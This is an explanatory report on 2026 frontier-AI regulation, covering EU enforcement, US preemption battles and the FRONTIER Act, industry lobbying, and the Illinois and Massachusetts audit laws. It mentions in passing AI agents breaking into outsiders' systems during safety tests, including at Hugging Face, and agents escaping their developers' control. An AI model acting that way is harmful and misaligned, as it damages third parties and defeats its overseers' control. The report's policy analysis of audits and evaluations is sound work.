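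The Commission used those powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, says that the Commission sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models and copyright questions to about 20 others. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The Commission also sent guidance on how outsiders should evaluate the models, which was the subject companies had fought over hardest when the experts drafted the Code.

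The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but the Commission can fine a model provider that ignores one. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that if the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, require changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had not announced any breaches or fines.

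The agent intrusions prompted part of this inquiry. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient. It also reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One difficulty is that the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Her reading fits the duty to notify the Commission while a model is still in development. The Commission's case is easier for models already on sale in the EU when the tests took place.

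Accounts also differ on how the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. According to a headline linked from Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both can be true, because OpenAI went public only a day after its staff made the connection to Hugging Face, so a report several days after the blog post could still have met the Code's five-day deadline.

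The AI Office's capacity is a more lasting problem. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Virkkunen herself says the models are now so advanced that assessing them takes rare expertise and enough time. The omnibus requires the EU to give the office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget process. Until the EU does so, the office will depend heavily on what developers and their chosen evaluators tell it.

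### The push for industry-led standards

In September 2026, leading developers called for a larger industry role in setting safety standards in Europe. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want industry practices to evolve quickly alongside government oversight. The two companies argue that this could reduce cybersecurity risks and prevent a "race to the bottom", and they also want more coordination on the pace of development.

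The best argument for this is that rules quickly become outdated. Legislators agreed on the 10^25 threshold in 2023, and a test written for a chatbot that answers questions can miss what an agent does over several days. Developers also see failures first. After the intrusions, Anthropic could write detailed rules for outside testers within weeks, while the omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law.

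One objection to relying on industry practice is that companies would be setting the tests they have to pass. Bengio's remark about homework was about the Code, but the same reasoning applies here. Developers benefit from tests that their models already pass, and large developers benefit from procedures that smaller rivals cannot afford. The intrusions also count against relying on industry practice, because Anthropic, Google and Meta had all used the same testing firm without catching the fault in its setup.

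How well a technical standard protects the public depends largely on who has the final say over it. If companies draft the standard and the Commission can reject it, choose the evaluators and fine those who break it, the public keeps most of the protection and benefits from the companies' knowledge. The Code already comes close to this arrangement, since the Commission must assess whether it covers the legal duties. If meeting an industry standard were enough to prove compliance, developers would in effect decide how much risk they may put on others. The government oversight that Google DeepMind and Anthropic mention could fit either arrangement.

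### Whether companies complied or held products back

Companies have threatened to leave Europe more often than they have left. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI later signed the Code. Mistral, which had asked for a pause in applying the Act, also signed.

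The best-documented delays to AI products in the EU had causes other than the systemic-risk duties. Google launched its Bard chatbot there about two months after its wide international release in 2023, following questions from Ireland's data protection regulator. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU models that handle images as well as text. It blamed unpredictable regulation, and its dispute at the time was over the use of Europeans' personal data for training. These cases show that European rules can delay or prevent access to products, but not that the systemic-risk duties have done so. American policy has also restricted access. According to CSIS, a US export directive of June 2026 blocked people without American citizenship from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

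There is more evidence of compliance, though much of it comes from the Commission, which has an interest in presenting its law as a success. The Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it. But CSIS cites a 2025 Oxford study that found the Code's safety measures closely aligned with the frameworks companies had already published, so compliance may have required little change from those companies. The clearest additions are that a company cannot drop its duties when a rival speeds up, and that an authority can demand evidence.

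The intrusions offer a rough test of how well the duties work without penalties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed the Code and Meta had not, yet models from all four broke into outsiders' systems. Four companies are too few for a firm comparison, especially as three of them disclosed failures in the same contractor's tests. The intrusions with known dates also took place before 2 August 2026, the first day developers could be fined for breaking these rules.

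## The federal fight over state laws, and the money behind it

No American law gives a federal agency general powers like those of the EU's AI Office, so a few state laws are the main binding safety rules for frontier developers in the United States. Since 2025, President Donald Trump and Republicans in Congress have tried several times to preempt these laws. A preempting federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more than the federal law does, or a floor, which displaces only weaker state laws.

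### Attempts to stop the states

In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, with no federal safety rules in return. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on removing it, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counts the vote as a defeat for the tech companies' side, led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). OpenAI had signalled its position in March 2025 by proposing regulatory relief in return for cooperating with the government, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA*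 (2026).

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme. The tech industry welcomed the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

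But a president cannot repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this argument against each of the administration's moves, including a statement on preemption that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026. Pressure can still lead a state to change its own law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before a judge had decided either case, the state replaced the act with a weaker law based on notices.

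The White House also intervened in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, had proposed a bill with the same computing threshold and 15-day deadline for reporting incidents as California's SB 53, plus child-protection plans for chatbots. In February 2026 the White House called the bill "unfixable", and it died in the state senate after clearing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Because the bill mostly copied California's, the strength of the objection suggests that the administration was worried about more than differences between state rules.

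On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed the framework's emphasis on American leadership and warned that an overly restrictive approach might face legal challenges.

### Federal rules dropped or weakened

The administration also removed federal safety rules. In September 2024, Biden administration officials proposed requiring AI companies to report their experiments to the government, to help prevent dangerous accidents. The New Republic's *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions*, which summarises an investigation by the news site The Lever, reports that OpenAI and AI investors resisted the rule. Trump ended Biden's AI policies soon after taking office in January 2025, and his administration formally withdrew the rule that December.

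Between those two dates, AI executives gave heavily to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. Elon Musk gave $5 million in June 2025, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in September. A company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given $5 million just before the inauguration.

The timing does not show that these gifts bought the withdrawal. The Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump had already abandoned the policy behind the rule when the Brockmans donated. The donors may have been seeking access or rewarding decisions they liked.

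In May 2026, Trump postponed an executive order on testing frontier models. On 2 June he signed a scaled-back cybersecurity order. It asks some companies to give the government 30 days to review a frontier model before release, according to Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Such a review depends on the company's agreement.

Yet that same month the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline, and the government delayed OpenAI's latest model, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Developers had few general rules to follow, but they could not predict when officials would step in. Even a company that dislikes regulation might prefer a law that sets out when the government can stop a release.

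### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft law that combined safety duties with a three-year preemption clause, which would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two trade groups among the draft's supporters, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council. The consumer group Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, America's main federation of trade unions, criticised the preemption clause.

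The two sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. In July, they introduced the safety provisions as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Its duties increase with a developer's size, and each size group in the table must also meet the duties of the groups above it.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has begun training a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
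| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework that meets federal minimums and follow it; pay for a yearly compliance audit; report risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Have a licensed outside body assess, at least every six months, whether its safeguards are adequate |

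Fines under the bill could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continues. A month-long violation could cost $30 million, whereas SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The bill also counts any loss of control of a model as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the escape of its agents in July. Anthropic's cases are less clear, because the bill doesn't define loss of control and Anthropic's models were following instructions to attack.

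The outside body would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard counts harm to strangers, which a developer's own accounts leave out, but it compares only total benefits with total risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $10 billion. The model would pass even if a $1 billion precaution could remove most of the danger. Under a better standard, the body would check whether each further precaution is worth its cost.

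The developer must answer the outside body's recommendations in writing. The bill does not require the developer to adopt them, though later regulations could.

The strongest power would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful defiance could mean up to ten years in prison. Because the power covers internal use, it could apply to an unreleased model like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

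This would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. A hearing and a right to go to court would give developers some protection from improvised interventions.

### What the bill would take from the states

In return, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The June draft had a three-year limit, but the bar in the July bill has no end date. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers existing laws, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office says it is aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

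States could still enforce general laws, regulate how businesses use AI and protect children. Victims could therefore still sue a developer under ordinary state law.

The bar would leave two gaps. It covers developers of any AI model, while the federal duties cover only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A smaller but dangerous model would therefore face no federal audit, and states could not require one. This would worsen the problem Governor Newsom cited as his reason for vetoing SB 1047. The bar would also take effect as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, so California's framework duty could lapse months before the federal one began.

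Advocates of regulation were divided over the bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that favours mandatory audits, called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the preemption clause and complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let members of the public report incidents confidentially, but it lacks the protection against retaliation that SB 53 gives employees.

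On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would make the federal standard a minimum instead of a maximum, so that more protective state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him.

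Under a federal floor, someone has to decide whether the state or federal law is stronger. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while the federal bill gives them 72 hours, but SB 53 has stronger whistleblower protections. If judges compared the laws as a whole, California could lose those protections or keep the slower deadline. Comparing them clause by clause would avoid this, but developers would have to follow a mixture of state and federal provisions.

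### The Senate talks and the November elections

Senators were negotiating a tougher bargain. Their draft combined a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and preemption of state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care would be closer to California's vetoed SB 1047 than to the disclosure laws that followed it.

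By late September, talks between Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as saying the two parties had still not agreed on the bill. The parties could not act in committee before the election.

Two senators tried a faster route, unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats. On 16 September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance a bill requiring advanced AI models to have an emergency shutdown switch. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the bill might cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks, according to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anews, 2026). On 29 September, Mark Warner, a Virginia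 Democrat, sought consent for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports, citing Warner's office, that Cruz objected. The objections are weak evidence of how either bill would have fared in an ordinary vote.

In the November elections the Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. House Democrats then elected Ted Lieu as their caucus chair. He has said he would reject a bill that stops states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. His own AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the act excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties.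 For both reasons, it would not cover the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill.

Democrats still need Republican votes, since most Senate bills require 60 votes to proceed and Trump can veto what Congress passes. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes Trump as hostile to anything that could hinder the industry. Cruz has said he hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk next year, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

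### Whether fifty state laws are unworkable

CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. These totals are a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers, because Trahan's office names only three state frontier safety laws. The FRONTIER Act would displace those three but leave states free to regulate how businesses use AI, where a company operating nationwide is likely to face the most varied rules.

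California's and New York's laws do not conflict in the strict sense, because a company can obey both. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and one framework can contain everything the two states require.

Duplication still costs money. Suppose that complying with each state's law costs a developer $2 million a year. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, complying in three states would cost about 1 per cent of revenue, but complying in all fifty would cost 20 per cent. The patchwork argument is therefore more about future costs than present ones, and it is strongest for developers just large enough for the laws to cover them.

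A stronger argument for federal law is that one state's decision affects people in the others. If California delayed a model, people in the other 49 states might wait for it too, but they would also benefit if California's rules prevented a catastrophe. California's legislators have little reason to consider either effect, which is a reason to make the rule national but not to make it weak.

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94 per cent, would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends mostly on how much state laws slow adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

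The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general. Requiring a few developers to publish a safety framework is unlikely to stop many businesses from adopting AI, so the $600 billion does not justify displacing the three frontier laws. Nor does a gain to the federal budget benefit the public if it comes with harm to people who are not compensated.

We can judge whether conflicting rules are the industry's real objection by looking at what federal law it would accept instead. The ten-year moratorium offered no federal standard. The two trade groups that backed the June draft can more credibly say that conflicting rules are their objection, because the draft included audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million a day. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, quotes Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, as saying that large developers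 and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside audits.

CCIA's position is less clear. It was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the FRONTIER Act, but that does not mean it opposes the act. In May it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, saying the law risked "a fragmented regulatory environment", but the governor signed it. If CCIA endorsed a strict federal ceiling, that would be good evidence that fragmentation is its real concern.

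### Lobbying in Washington

Federal disclosures show each company's lobbying spending by quarter. The figures for April to June come mainly from Axios, and those for July to September from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), which covers only OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia.

| Company | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
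|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | — |
| Google | $3.57 million | — |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | — |
| Anthropic | Nearly $2 million | $2.11 million |
| Nvidia | About $1.4 million | $2.15 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the three companies' third-quarter total at $7.5 million, but the amounts in the companies' filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, which also make exact comparisons between the companies difficult. The quarter was a record for all three by either count.

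The filings list subjects but, as Exame observes, don't show whether a company supported or opposed a particular clause. Anthropic's filings covered child safety, export controls and the electricity costs of data centres, while OpenAI's covered cybersecurity tests, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Anthropic was also fighting export controls on its own models, so its record spending doesn't measure how much it opposed or supported safety rules.

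### Money in the elections

Election spending is far larger than these sums. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", received $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman, separate from their gift to MAGA Inc. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and its two founders gave a combined $50 million. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) found that the group was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races. It supported Republicans such as Andy Barr in Kentucky and Julia Letlow in Louisiana. *AI titans influencing regulation* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that it also backed five House Democrats in April.

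Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that an affiliate, Think Big, began by spending $118,350 against him in late 2025. The group's leaders accused Bores of promoting legislation that would "handcuff" the whole country's progress on AI.

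Leading the Future's opposition to Bores is better evidence of its aims than a lobbying form. The group says it wants a single national law, which Bores could have worked on as a member of Congress. Opposing him suggests that it also objected to what such a law might contain.

Anthropic funded the other side, giving at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes federal preemption. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called preemption of state rules "too blunt". Another group, Guardrails Alliance, formed to counter Leading the Future. The Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders together gave Leading the Future nearly twice as much as Anthropic gave Public First Action. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the imbalance when he told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

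Anthropic's spending is consistent with both its support for SB 53 and its commercial interest in keeping state laws that resemble its existing practices.

OpenAI's position is less clear. Its executives have called for federal safety rules, while its president, Greg Brockman, funded a group that fights many of them. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, and Brockman wrote in 2025 that supporting AI does not mean opposing regulation. Reuters, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the couple withdrew a pledge of another $25 million. They may have changed their minds or wanted to avoid criticism. Their first $25 million was about 16 times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in its record quarter.

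It is harder to show that money changed a result than to trace where it went. Transformer reported that Governor Hochul was considering a weaker RAISE Act shortly after the advertisements against Bores began, but trade groups had already opposed the bill for months, and Hochul gave her own reasons. Election victories are also weak evidence, because a group that backs likely winners will have a good record even if it changes no votes.

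The industry has also spent large sums and lost. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Trahan published her floor proposal 16 days after the election.

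## Outside audits in Illinois and Massachusetts: where the companies divided

Under an Illinois law, an outside auditor must check every year, starting in 2028, whether each large AI developer follows its own safety rules. The law revived an idea from California's vetoed SB 1047 while Congress was debating whether to override state laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law but disagreed over a Massachusetts proposal that would also have outsiders judge how dangerous the models are.

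### What Illinois requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The law has the same computing threshold as California's and New York's laws, 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The act's thresholds for catastrophic risk match California's, which are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

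The duties start in stages:

- From 1 January 2027, developers must report critical safety incidents and publish a report with each new model. Large developers must also register with the state and share the cost of running the law.
- From 1 January 2028, large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year. A company that grows past the revenue threshold later has 90 days before the audit duty applies.
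- By 1 January 2029, the state must produce its first anonymised summary of incidents.

A developer has 72 hours to report an incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. The law defines an incident as California's does, so it would probably not cover most intrusions like those of 2026.

The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework and with the act's disclosure duties. The audit report must explain any material lapse, assess the developer's internal controls and include the lead auditor's signature. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes or making copies.

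The developer receives the report first and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removes. The act gives officials no clear right to the full text, and if they ask for the report, the developer can redact it on the same grounds.

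Only the attorney general can seek the main fines, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about two days. Victims cannot sue under the act, though they keep their rights under other laws. A published audit that records a broken safety promise could help a victim prove negligence in court, and developers may worry about that more than the fine.

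At the signing, Pritzker said the alternative was to let a few companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", according to the Daily Herald. The act makes broken promises easier to discover but does not make a developer pay for the harm its models do to others.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic accepted it

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, praised the bill as a "thoughtful framework" in a statement carried by clawdbytes' *Illinois lawmakers just passed America's strongest AI safety bill* (2026). Anthropic's head of state and local policy, Cesar Fernandez, said the requirements mirror what leading developers already do voluntarily. He valued the law as a "baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet", according to a news article reposted on SoylentNews.

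Fernandez's remark supports two explanations. The law costs Anthropic little because it resembles the company's existing practice, and it stops rivals from saving money by doing less. The SoylentNews article suggests that large firms may also gain because smaller ones would struggle to comply. That is unconvincing for the audit requirement, since companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt. The requirement would constrain other large developers with weaker safety practices.

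Lehane said OpenAI also wanted other states to pass similar laws, apparently so that it would not have to follow many different ones. This was a change from 2024, when OpenAI told California that frontier safety was a federal matter. It had also supported an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability. Congress had still not passed a safety law by 2026, so a company that wanted uniform rules could reasonably turn to the states. But a mild law that many states copy can discourage a stricter one, and within three months OpenAI was citing Illinois as the model that Massachusetts should follow.

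Other parts of the act make it easier for companies to accept. The act bars Illinois cities from regulating frontier models. It also lets a developer comply by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, if that law requires comparable audits. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, said he would have preferred federal regulation and acted only because Congress had not.

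Several trade groups opposed the bill. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, lists NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, and says they argued that the bill was premature because nobody had yet certified any auditors or settled on auditing methods and safety standards. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, complained that companies would have to open sensitive systems to "untested auditors" under a regime that was "all liability and no standards". His group's members include Google and Apple.

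The complaint about liability is exaggerated, because the act creates no new right for victims to sue and limits the fines. The complaint about auditors is stronger. The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) points out that the act requires "demonstrated competence" but no licence, and sets up no body to discipline bad auditors. Accounting firms know how to check a company against written rules but lack expertise in frontier models, while specialist AI testers have that expertise but usually test models rather than certify compliance.

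The NYU centre replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will create demand for auditors. Electrical safety testing offers a precedent. In 1894 an insurance investigator opened the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical products when the technology was new and causing fires. A profession can develop after customers or legislators start asking for its services, but the first audits may be poor.

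### Checking a promise and testing a model

The Illinois act requires an audit of whether the company kept its own rules. Some press accounts, including the one on SoylentNews, described the audit more broadly, as safety testing of models.

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to ask each new model 100 questions about making a dangerous virus, and to add safeguards if the model answers more than 60 correctly. The newest model answers 55 correctly, so the company releases it without the safeguards. A compliance auditor would check the records to see whether staff ran the test, scored it honestly and followed the rule, and would pass the company if they did.

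An evaluator of the model would assess how dangerous it is. They might give the model better instructions or access to software tools and find that it answers 75 questions. They might also conclude that the limit of 60 was too high, or that the questions left out the hardest steps in making a virus. The company would then have kept its promise and still released a dangerous model. A company can also break its promise by skipping a test on a model that turns out to be harmless.

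An auditor can check compliance without settling what counts as safe, which is a practical advantage because, as the NYU centre notes, safety benchmarks remain contested. But an audit can only be as demanding as the framework it checks against. The centre found that several developers make commitments too vague to check, such as a statement that the company "may" ask outside experts for advice. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law.

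Evaluations can miss a dangerous ability if testers don't try hard enough to draw it out, so a failure to find one doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Testing can also harm outsiders, as the intrusions during Irregular's tests showed.

Timing matters much more for an evaluation than for a compliance audit. Suppose a developer releases a new model every two months, starting in February, and an outsider reports once a year, in December. By then people have been using the February model for ten months. This delay is tolerable for a compliance audit, because the same staff and procedures will probably handle the next model, and the company can fix any problems in how they work. But if an evaluation finds that the February model was dangerous, the harm may already have happened.

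If evaluations took place every four months, a new model could be in use for up to about four months before outside scrutiny, or two months on average if releases were evenly spread. That is a long time for a model with a serious flaw, and a company could release and replace a model between two evaluations. Only testing each model before release would prevent this. If the developer also had to wait for a favourable result, the evaluation would become a form of prior approval.

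### The Massachusetts clause

The Massachusetts Senate attached its AI rules to a large economic development bill. According to EIN Presswire's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*, the committee's draft required safety frameworks but only had a commission consider outside audits. In July 2026 the Senate adopted an amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), that requires a yearly compliance audit much like Illinois's and a separate evaluation of the models.

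Under the amendment, a large developer must publish a risk report at least every 180 days. The report covers the developer's released models and any model in internal use that is materially more capable than those. It must include enough evidence for a reasonable reader to reach a similar conclusion about the danger.

At least once every 120 days, an independent evaluator must then assess each type of catastrophic risk. The evaluator also examines how far the models can automate AI research, reviews the company's latest risk report and says whether it disagrees with any of the claims. The developer must give the evaluator access to its most capable models and provide reasonable answers to relevant questions.

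| | Illinois audit | Massachusetts evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the company follow its framework and the act? | How dangerous are the models, and is the company's own assessment sound? |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every 120 days |
| Who publishes the report | The developer | The evaluator, with a link on the developer's website |
| Independence rule | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No financial, operational or management dependence on the developer |
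| Earliest start | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027 |

The evaluator has 30 days after delivering its report to publish a version of it. The developer can still have trade secrets and security details removed, but the evaluator must judge whether the redactions in the company's own risk report were appropriate. This makes it harder for a developer to hide a bad result by claiming that it must stay secret.

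Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that Massachusetts could not use the findings to halt a model's development. A developer could keep selling a model after a damning evaluation, but it would have to explain that decision to customers, investors and perhaps later a court. This gives the developer more reason to be careful than a disclosure it wrote itself would. People outside the company would also learn of the danger from someone other than the seller.

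The clause may never become law. The House passed its version of the bill by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July, without any rules for frontier AI. The Senate passed its version on 24 July, and the House rejected it on 30 July, according to the Massachusetts General Court's *An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth* (2026). Both chambers then sent the bill to a conference committee of three senators and three representatives, including Barry Finegold, who sponsored the Senate's AI provisions.

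New rules let legislators vote on such bills after the old deadline of 31 July (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). Any bill still unfinished when the session ends on 5 January 2027 dies. The committee was still negotiating on 3 December, according to Mendelsohn (2026) in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. The Senate's budget chair was optimistic, but his House counterpart said legislators might not finish all 12 bills then in conference. Governor Maura Healey would also have to accept the safety rules. She left them out of her original proposal and wants to attract AI companies to the state.

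### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say about Massachusetts

Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan. This is better evidence that Anthropic is willing to accept constraints than its support for the Illinois law, because outsiders would examine its models three times a year and publish their disagreements. Anthropic could still have a commercial motive if it expects its models to compare well with its rivals'.

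OpenAI wants Massachusetts to copy Illinois. Donnie Fowler, its head of state policy, told Ryan that inconsistency between states "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion". He compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The comparison is fair, but with it Fowler also concedes that nobody does the more thorough examination in Illinois.

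OpenAI also argues that the evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the dangers legislators fear. Such a delay would harm outsiders, but the amendment doesn't require an evaluation before a release, and it lets a developer release a model while one is under way. Any delay would have to be indirect, for instance if the work occupied the company's safety staff or if managers chose to wait for the result.

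Google objects that no testing standards exist yet, which leaves both the results and compliance uncertain, according to *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (Drecksler, 2026), which summarizes a report by The Information. The amendment's timetable lends this objection some support, because the state's attorney general would have a year after the bill took effect to publish standards for evaluators, while the evaluations could begin well before that deadline. Two evaluators could then examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions, with no agreed way to decide between them.

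The uncertainty about compliance is smaller than it sounds, because a developer complies by hiring a suitable evaluator, giving it access and letting it publish, even if the developer does not pass the evaluation. Legislators could address much of Google's objection by starting the evaluations a few months after the standards appear.

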